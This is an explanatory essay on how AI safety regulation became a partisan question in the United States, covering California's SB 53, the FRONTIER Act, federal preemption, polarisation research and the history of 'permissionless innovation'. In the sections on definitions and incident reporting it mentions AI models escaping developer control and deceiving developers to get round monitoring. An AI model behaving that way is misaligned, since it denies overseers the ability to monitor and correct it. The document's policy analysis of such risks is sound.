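# Party politics and AI safety in the United States: "permissionless innovation", "Little Tech" and mood affiliation

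## Terms, institutions and what polarisation means

American legislators took up artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s, and for several years the two parties mostly worked on it together. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) dates the cooperative period to 2017–2022 and describes the years since as more contested. Much of the dispute is over whether government should place binding duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Opponents of such duties often appeal to "permissionless innovation", the principle that new technology should be lawful by default, or speak for "Little Tech", the startups they expect regulation to hurt. Supporters reply that some possible harms are so large that government should act before they occur.

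Three companies come up throughout. Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups and coined the term "Little Tech". *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) describes the firm's constitutional argument against state AI laws. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, build the kind of model that safety laws cover.

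### Frontier AI and its neighbours

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, a safety law from September 2025, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, has the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

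Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, but it is useful because a company can calculate it in advance. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review the definition every year, with a preference for tests that a developer can apply before training starts. California's legislators also conceded in the text that smaller models might one day pose the same dangers and need their own law.

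SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that talks one teenager into self-harm and a hiring program that turns down qualified applicants because of their race.

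Legislators regulate those other harms far more often than they regulate frontier safety. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, calls SB 53 one of the first state laws aimed specifically at frontier safety, and lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions among the subjects other states address. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, counted more than 149 key AI laws in at least 40 states since 2019, under governments of both parties. A trade group counted 1,134 bills and 131 enactments in 2025 alone. The two counts use different rules about what to include, but frontier safety is a small part of "AI regulation" in both.

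The party lines shift from one dispute to the next, as the dispute over bias illustrates. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against algorithmic discrimination, meaning bias in automated decisions about things like jobs, schooling and loans. A draft of President Trump's executive order on state AI laws, leaked in November 2025, attacked both that law and SB 53. Bullock compared the draft with the order Trump signed in December and found that the final version kept the criticism of Colorado but dropped every mention of SB 53 and of catastrophic risk.

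Child safety divides people in yet another way. Bullock notes that Republican attempts to override state AI laws have typically made some concession on it, because activists in both parties care about it. According to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026), the signed order commits the White House to sparing state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI in any bill it proposes. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give Washington the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Fiefia is not waiting for that division to be settled, and is sponsoring a Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports. On jobs, the political scientist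 Kyle Saunders writes in *AIPolitics 18* (2026) that he hears similar complaints from left-wing Democrats and populist Republicans, who then propose different remedies.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest that this variety arises because neither party is firmly identified with a new issue, so the issue tends to divide legislators along the lines of whichever older dispute a bill ties it to. A bill that presents AI as a matter of racial justice or consumer protection triggers existing party loyalties, while one that presents it as a technical puzzle for academics may not. The choice of remedy and who testifies can also trigger them. Their evidence is suggestive more than conclusive. They approached 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices answered the survey. Their four case studies all concern laws that passed, which leaves out any bill that failed because of partisan conflict.

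A claim that "Republicans oppose AI regulation", or that voters want more of it, means little unless we know which regulation it refers to. NBC's exit poll in November 2026 combined AI and data centres in a single finding, but a voter angry about a data centre's electricity demand may have no opinion about AI and biological weapons.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

SB 53 consists mostly of safety rules that apply before anything has gone wrong. A large developer has to publish a plan that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects its models' weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments. It also has to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses only in-house.

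None of these provisions requires the company to get permission. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, and the law then requires it to follow its published plan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger proposal from Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, under which government could halt the deployment of a catastrophically risky model.

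Other rules apply after somebody has been harmed. Injured people can sue for compensation, which is liability, and prosecutors can bring charges if there was a crime. Much of this law needs no new statute because it rests on state common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) gives the usual argument for common law, which is that it fills the gaps regulators leave by deterring harmful conduct as well as compensating victims. These rules can therefore prevent some harm, provided that companies expect victims to win and the damages to be large enough to matter.

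Incident reporting falls between regulation before harm and regulation after it, because a report follows an incident but can come before a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents on the statute's list involve actual injury. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

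### States, Congress and the president

States have written most American AI law because Congress has not. State laws stand unless they conflict with the Constitution or federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption when federal rules fill a field so completely that they leave no room for state rules, or when state and federal law conflict. The two conflict when nobody could comply with both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but the Congressional Research Service observes that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

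A statute can also contain savings clauses, which protect named kinds of state law from preemption. Congress can choose whether a federal standard is a ceiling, which states may not go beyond, or a floor, which they may add to. The argument over the FRONTIER Act centres on that choice. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting), with savings clauses for matters such as the protection of minors. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that turns the ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

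Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for companies that operate nationally, and they think federal agencies have more expertise than state legislatures or juries. Critics want states to be free to experiment and think state governments answer more directly to citizens. When Congress preempts state laws, it can set a strict federal standard, a weak one or none. Bullock complains that advocates now call preemption a "federal framework" because a national AI policy is more popular than a ban on state policies.

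A president cannot preempt state law with an executive order, which is an instruction to federal officials and not a law. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones and withhold certain broadband grants from the states that had them. The Brennan Center points out that the order gave the agencies no new legal powers. Bullock considers the legal arguments for the lawsuits weak, including a16z's argument that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily, and expects the threat to grants to matter most. More than $21 billion of broadband money may be at risk. California and New York can do without their share more easily than a small rural state can, so the pressure falls hardest on states that Republicans govern.

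Only Congress, then, can override state AI laws wholesale, and the Senate's rules make that difficult. Senators can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, which is called a filibuster. *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, although final passage needs only a simple majority. Democrats won 56 seats in November 2026, so they will need at least four Republicans to end debate on most bills. Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) found the party divided over changing the rule. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) argues that a change might achieve little before 2029 because Trump can veto what the new majority passes. A federal AI safety law in the next two years will almost certainly need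 support from both parties. On the panel that Keith covered, an industry lobbyist expected some movement in Congress, but neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate expected a comprehensive law within a year.

Outside donors can try to influence the people who cast those votes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates. Super PACs grew out of court decisions in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a super PAC must report its donors and may not give money to a candidate or party. It also may not coordinate its spending with a campaign. In 2026, two networks of super PACs that opposed each other over AI bought advertisements.

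### What polarisation means

People use "polarisation" for several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Elite polarisation is growing distance between the parties' politicians, while mass polarisation is growing distance between voters. In the review essay *Fear and Loathing in American Politics*, Iyengar (2024) starts with the traditional measure, the ideological distance between the parties, and finds clear evidence that elected officials have diverged. Whether voters have also diverged is a separate question.

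Party sorting, in which people move to the party that matches their views, can also widen the gap between parties without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 200 voters rate their support for AI safety regulation from 0 to 10. A hundred want strict rules and answer 7, and the other hundred want light rules and answer 3. Party A begins with 55 strict voters and 45 light ones, and Party B with 45 strict and 55 light. Their averages are 5.2 and 4.8, a gap of 0.4. Then 30 light voters leave A for B, and 30 strict voters leave B for A. The averages become 6.4 and 3.6, so the gap grows sevenfold to 2.8, although no voter's rating has changed.

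The same starting point can lead elsewhere:

| Change from the starting point | Party A average | Party B average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 60 voters switch party; no one changes views | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 60 voters switch views to match their party's majority; no one changes party | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Every 7 becomes a 9 and every 3 becomes a 1; no one changes party | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |

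The middle two rows are identical, although the first shows sorting and the second shows people following a party cue, a signal from their leaders about which side is theirs. A researcher could distinguish the two only by questioning the same people more than once. In the last row, every voter has become more extreme but the party gap has barely moved, so a small gap does not prove that the public is moderate.

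Political scientists call dislike between the parties' supporters affective polarisation, which Iyengar describes as intense conflict and ill will across the party divide. It does not require much disagreement about policy. Mason (2015) argues that sorting itself increases partisan bias, activism and anger, and that scholars had not clearly separated this social polarisation from how far apart people are on the issues. On her account, the 60 voters who changed party in the example could leave both sides angrier with each other even though opinions had not changed.

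Political scientists also disagree about whether politicians or voters move first. On one account, politicians take positions and voters follow. Saunders, who has argued the other side since the 1990s, thinks that voters with consistent views recognise their party once its leaders make their own position clear. AI safety will become as partisan as leaders choose to make it if the first account is right, but if voters' existing commitments matter more, a leader's signal will persuade only those already inclined to agree. Saunders sees a split over AI that runs through both parties, with a16z among the pro-AI Republicans, but he stresses that he has mapped politicians, donors and policy experts. He leaves open whether the electorate divides along the same line, and in the polling he had seen, voters ranked AI well below inflation and health care as a priority.

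## How AI safety became a party question

### Cooperation, 2017 to 2024

House members founded an AI caucus in 2017, and senators founded one in 2019. Both had members from both parties, but neither could make law. Jacobson and colleagues list 13 bipartisan AI bills, on subjects from deepfake scams to the risks of AI in federal agencies. All 13 date from 2023, just after the cooperative period they describe, so the change was gradual. Sponsoring a bill also commits a politician to less than voting for one does. Jacobson and colleagues also cite the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories. It passed the Senate 64 to 33 and the House 243 to 187, but most Republicans in both chambers voted against it.

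In autumn 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, ran a series of closed forums on AI with two Republican senators and one other Democrat. On 30 October, without waiting for a bill, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The order also told agencies to act on discrimination by algorithms, workers' rights, privacy and the immigration of skilled engineers. Republican critics objected that the reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for securing military supplies.

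In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. They called it "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. They did not distinguish between its safety tests and its sections on discrimination.

House members of both parties were still working together in the same months. In February 2024 the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later wrote the FRONTIER Act, co-chaired it with Ted Lieu, a Democrat. Their report that December made 89 recommendations. Members agreed that existing agencies should regulate AI within their own fields and that Congress should legislate step by step. They recommended only further study of whether federal law should override state law,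 a question that would soon divide the parties. Democrats had no settled position on frontier safety either. In September 2024 California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that his own party's legislators had passed.

### The repeal and the fight over state law

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and three days later signed an order to remove barriers to AI development. Frontier developers no longer had to report to the federal government, and Congress, where Republicans now controlled both chambers, did not replace the requirement. In February Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international summit in Paris, part of a series that began with a meeting on AI safety. Jacobson and colleagues quote him telling the audience that safety was not his subject and that he was "here to talk about AI opportunity."

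The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Policy changed less than the new names suggest, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still assigned the centre to test frontier models for national security risks.

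In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, which passed the House by a single vote with no Democrat in favour. The bill also cut taxes and health spending, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the ban.

In a separate vote on 1 July 2025, the Senate removed the bar from the bill by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast records. Some of the 99 still wanted preemption but lacked the votes to pass it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the effort in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety. It collapsed when his colleague Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support, and Cruz then voted to remove the bar. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again.

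Trump's order of 11 December 2025 directed the executive branch to curb state AI laws, which Congress had twice refused to do. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, also a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee unanimously, but it died in the state Senate. In Colorado, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. Before any court ruled, the Democratic governor signed a replacement that the privacy group EPIC criticised for dropping safety and testing requirements.

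On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Federal pressure evidently worked in some states, but it did not stop the states as a group. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president warned them not to.

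### Bills, an order and an accord in 2026

The White House still needed Congress to make its policy last. On 20 March 2026 it published a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have written several existing federal programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). According to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), the override applied to state laws on how companies develop models and left states free to regulate how people use them.

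A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", in the words of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Then 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its three-year freeze on state laws. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against laws that Congress had not meant to touch.

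Trump signed another order in the same month. It directed officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026). *AI After The Midterms* also lists voluntary review of frontier models before release among the administration's current practices. Trump had ended compulsory reporting for the same companies less than 18 months earlier.

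On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original co-sponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's main duties. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and how well it performs, and keep a plan for managing risk. They would also have to hire independent auditors, report incidents and continue to assess their models for catastrophic risk. The duties would increase with the size of the developer.

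The bill goes well beyond disclosure. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Biden's order contained no such power, yet a Republican proposed this one. By November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Libertarians object to powers of this kind. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues on free speech grounds that officials who can shut down a model can also punish a company whose model produces content they dislike. Cato wants a narrow definition of catastrophic risk and a hearing before a judge.

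By September, Republican leaders disagreed about Congress's role in AI. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", while Trump saw no role for Congress, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that Trump had dismissed the dangers as a "hoax", but more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took them seriously.

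Neither Thune's opening nor the dissent produced a law. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in mid-September that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterms, although a few senators were still trying. Two weeks later the only plausible measure left was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to oversee it.

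On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies, which NDTV Profit lists as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes the terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signing followed reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been causing damage online, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

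Both the Accord and the FRONTIER Act include outside audits. So by the autumn of 2026, the president and the bill's sponsors disagreed less about what a frontier developer should do than about whether the law should require it. Sanders and Casar instead wanted development to stop.

### Since the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control on 3 January. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many bills on AI and data centres, after a Republican Congress that mostly promoted AI development. They have not decided what the bills should do.

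The day after the election, the Arizona representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, replied "Yes!" Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has a more conventional plan, which National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* summarises as enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable if their AI caused harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person to do. Other Democrats want to license AI companies or charter them as the federal government charters banks.

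Trahan is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would let stricter state laws stand and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. On 22 November, Obernolte still hoped to pass a bipartisan package in the old Congress. He said its main parts had been through the relevant committees and were waiting for the House floor, so that "we actually could get this done this year".

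Investigations will probably come before legislation, because a majority can open them without Republican votes or the president's signature. Leading House Democrats on the relevant committees have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress within 48 hours of detecting a safety incident or misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The new majority has yet to decide who will run its inquiries. Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and some future committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

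Trump says he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", but other Republicans have moved closer to the Democrats on particular subjects. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, and more than two dozen House members have joined. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus intends to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. Republican and Democratic governors, through the National Governors Association, asked Congress to leave the protection of consumers, workers and children to the states, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The federal government would handle national and international risks.

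The parties have agreed most widely on exports of AI chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 both Speaker Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. But Jeffries also promised to investigate Nvidia and what he called "corrupt abuse of power" at the Commerce Department (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on permits and electricity charges for data centres.

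Most frontier safety bills face worse odds because Trump can veto them and Senate Republicans can filibuster them. Cato welcomes this constraint, which it expects to block heavy regulation but leave room for narrow bills.

### What makes a new issue partisan

Jacobson and colleagues studied how party conflict enters a new subject, using the states in an earlier and quieter period. They emailed a survey in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states replied. Staff could answer for a legislator. They then examined the hearings, speeches and votes behind four cases of AI regulation that states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

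In the survey, about 96 per cent of respondents wanted AI to be carefully managed, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But views differed by party on who should manage AI and on particular uses of it.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
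| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Support for building up the government's own expertise in AI was about 31 points lower among Republicans. They also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a group policymakers should listen to. Yet 45 per cent of all respondents supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, and the parties did not differ significantly on that.

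The researchers also ran a principal component analysis, a method for finding a few scales that underlie many answers. The main scale ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation. It accounted for 54 per cent of the variation and had little to do with party. A second scale, which did track party, accounted for 21 per cent. In 2021, then, a legislator's party was a poor predictor of whether they worried about AI.

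The researchers use the survey and the cases to identify four things that can trigger party conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which existing policy area the issue falls into.

**Problem definitions.** In 2019, Idaho's legislators considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so he settled for requiring transparency, and the amended bill passed unanimously. Two years later in Colorado, supporters of a bill on insurance pricing kept the focus on discrimination, and it passed on a party-line vote. Biden's 2023 executive order fits this pattern. It combined safety tests for frontier models with measures on discrimination, and Republicans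 promised to repeal all of it as left-wing. But they also said it hindered innovation, and might well have attacked an order that covered only safety for the same reason.

Both parties in Illinois supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The researchers suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may have accepted a mild rule as a first step and Republicans may have accepted it to prevent a stronger one.

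The FRONTIER Act fits less well. Republicans sponsored it even though it has compulsory audits and a power to suspend models, the kind of hard regulation that most Republicans in the survey rejected. Its two main authors, Obernolte and Trahan, split over preemption, which is about whether the federal government or the states would make the rules. One could still call their original deal a pseudo-consensus, since Obernolte wanted a single national standard and Trahan no longer needed to offer one once Democrats had won Congress.

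Ten insurance associations testified against Colorado's insurance bill or asked for drastic changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. When the state considered limits on facial recognition by police and schools a year later, six academics testified in favour, only two industry witnesses were opposed, and some Republicans voted for the bill. Businesses sometimes support regulation. In Idaho, the bail industry helped draft the state's bill because it stood to lose income if software led to the release of more defendants.

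At the federal level, the White House Accord shows how the choice of participants can make an agreement partisan. Trump made it with six chief executives, a group that Republicans in the survey were more willing to listen to and that many Democrats had been campaigning against. Democrats might have received its demand for outside auditors more warmly if academics had proposed it to a committee.

**Policy area.** The researchers call the search for a favourable policy area "subsystem shopping". Supporters of Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime. Supporters of Idaho's bill presented it as a bill about government use of AI, and cited a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. There was a similar contest in 2025 over the ten-year bar on state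 AI laws. Its sponsors argued from economic competition with China. Opponents presented it as an attack on the right of states to protect children, which let them appeal to Republican governors and senators as well as Democrats.

The study is better evidence that these mechanisms exist than of how strong they are. Fewer than 2 per cent of the 7,355 legislators invited took part. The sample resembles all state legislators in sex, chamber and length of service, but 65 per cent of it is Republican, compared with 54 per cent of the full population. The most likely bias is that legislators interested in AI were more willing to answer questions about it, and the resemblance does not rule this out. Nobody from California or Texas replied. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around 15 points on each Democratic figure. The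 gaps on weapons and policing are too large to be due to chance, but the 12-point gap on automating work could be.

The study also covers only four enacted laws, so it cannot confirm the researchers' argument that the same mechanisms would operate in failed bills, where they are harder to observe. Its sample would exclude Fiefia's bill in Utah, which passed its committee without dissent and died after a letter from a president of Fiefia's own party. It would also exclude the ten-year bar, the Great American AI Act and, so far, the FRONTIER Act.

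All the evidence also predates the arguments about frontier models, since the survey closed months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The triggers are broad enough that someone looking back can find at least one in almost any dispute. A proper test would require coding the triggers in advance across bills that passed and bills that failed, then checking whether bills with more triggers drew more party-line votes.

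## The case for permissionless innovation

Opponents of frontier safety bills took their best-known phrase, "permissionless innovation", from internet engineers, who had used it to ask for regulation that would stop telephone and cable companies from deciding what people could do online. Free-market writers later used it to argue against requiring government permission, and it usually has that meaning in the dispute over AI.

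### From engineers to think tanks

The idea had a name by May 2006. That month the blog Our World in Balance (2006) carried a warning that telephone and cable companies would "abolish 'innovation without permission'" if the United States gave up network neutrality, the rule that carriers may not favour some online services over others. A month later Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and then worked for Google, used the same phrase before the Senate Judiciary Committee.

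Cerf (2006), in *Reconsidering our Communications Laws*, explained that Tim Berners-Lee had released the World Wide Web without asking the owners of any network. Cable television companies, by contrast, controlled what their customers could see. Cerf doubted that the internet's design could protect this freedom without help from the law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had dropped its rules against discrimination by broadband carriers the previous summer, and he asked Congress to restore them. His employer, Google, had a financial interest in these rules, since carriers were talking about charging companies like it for access to their customers.

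The phrase "permissionless innovation" appears in *FCC Net Neutrality Letter*, which Cerf, Crocker, Reed and colleagues addressed to the FCC's chairman on 15 October 2009. They supported the chairman's plan for neutrality rules, arguing that many successful companies had started online without having to negotiate with internet providers. CircleID's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) credits Cerf with coining the term, which is plausible but unproven.

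Cerf also used the phrase against governments. In *Keep the Internet Open*, a May 2012 newspaper article, he warned that proposals before the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, could lead to government controls that would diminish permissionless innovation. Other engineers used the phrase just as broadly. *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom.fm* (Kende 2014) quotes the head of the internet's main standards body as saying that most applications had needed neither a permit nor a commercial negotiation.

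This breadth caused trouble in April 2014 at NETmundial, a conference on internet governance in Brazil. The draft closing document called for governance that would "continue to allow permissionless innovation", and some readers took this as an attack on intellectual property and the rule of law. Daigle (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, replied on behalf of the engineers that they meant "openness, not anarchy" and assumed innovators would follow technical standards and local laws.

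Free-market writers had a different complaint. In *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*, Manne (2014) argued that the phrase ought to refer only to permission from government. He compared a company that needs a licence to use somebody's music or broadband network to a tenant who needs a lease, and saw nothing wrong with either requirement. When he learned that Cerf had meant private barriers, he added a note that the original idea was simply wrong. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *Wait, I Thought Permissionless Innovation Was a Thing* pointed out that the FCC's neutrality proposal would require network providers to get permission for many of the new things they wanted to do.

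### Thierer's argument

Manne credited Adam Thierer with developing the idea best. Thierer worked from 2010 to 2022 at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and then moved to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. His book on the subject came out in 2014, with an expanded edition two years later.

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) defines the principle as the view that experiments with new technologies and business models should generally be lawful unless somebody can make "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society, and that government can deal with problems later if any develop. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which on his definition would restrict or forbid an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. This is the strictest version of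 the precautionary principle, and many of the principle's supporters ask only that government be free to act before harm is certain.

Thierer first argues from history that new technologies usually alarm people, but that most of the harms they expect either never arrive or turn out to be manageable, because people change their habits, develop new norms and invent fixes. He also thinks that societies learn by trial and error. Some of what they need to know about a technology comes only from using it and making mistakes, so they can't learn it if the government stops them from using the technology.

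Thierer also argues that restrictions do harm that is hard to see. He takes this point from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economic writer who complained that people judge a policy by its visible effects and overlook what it prevented. Thierer's main example is the internet, which was closed to commerce until the early 1990s. In 1982, an MIT handbook warned students that using the network to send email for profit was illegal. The people behind the ban probably could not imagine the businesses it was preventing, and nobody campaigned for companies that did not yet exist.

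In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan tried to quantify such losses. They claim that the Food and Drug Administration's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, caused up to 15,000 deaths in the 1980s. They also cite a Mercatus model of driverless cars in which a regulatory delay of 5 per cent leads to 15,500 additional road deaths, and a delay of 25 per cent to 112,400.

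The car figures are forecasts that assume driverless cars will be much safer than human drivers. Thierer and O'Sullivan cite a possible fall in deaths of up to 90 per cent. Anyone who argues that hypothetical harms don't justify regulation has to explain why hypothetical benefits should count. Thierer answers that we should estimate both and compare them, but a fair comparison will sometimes favour regulation.

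Thierer and O'Sullivan argue that existing law already regulates AI. A company that sells a faulty algorithm can face claims for defective products, negligence or breach of contract, sometimes from thousands of customers in a class action. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. Other agencies apply their rules to AI in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, oversees medical uses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission monitors automated trading.

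If all this is right, a new restriction is more likely to do harm than good unless there is specific evidence for it, so Thierer places the burden of proof on whoever proposes one. His conclusion depends on the claims about past fears and existing law, and critics dispute both for harms that courts could not repair afterwards.

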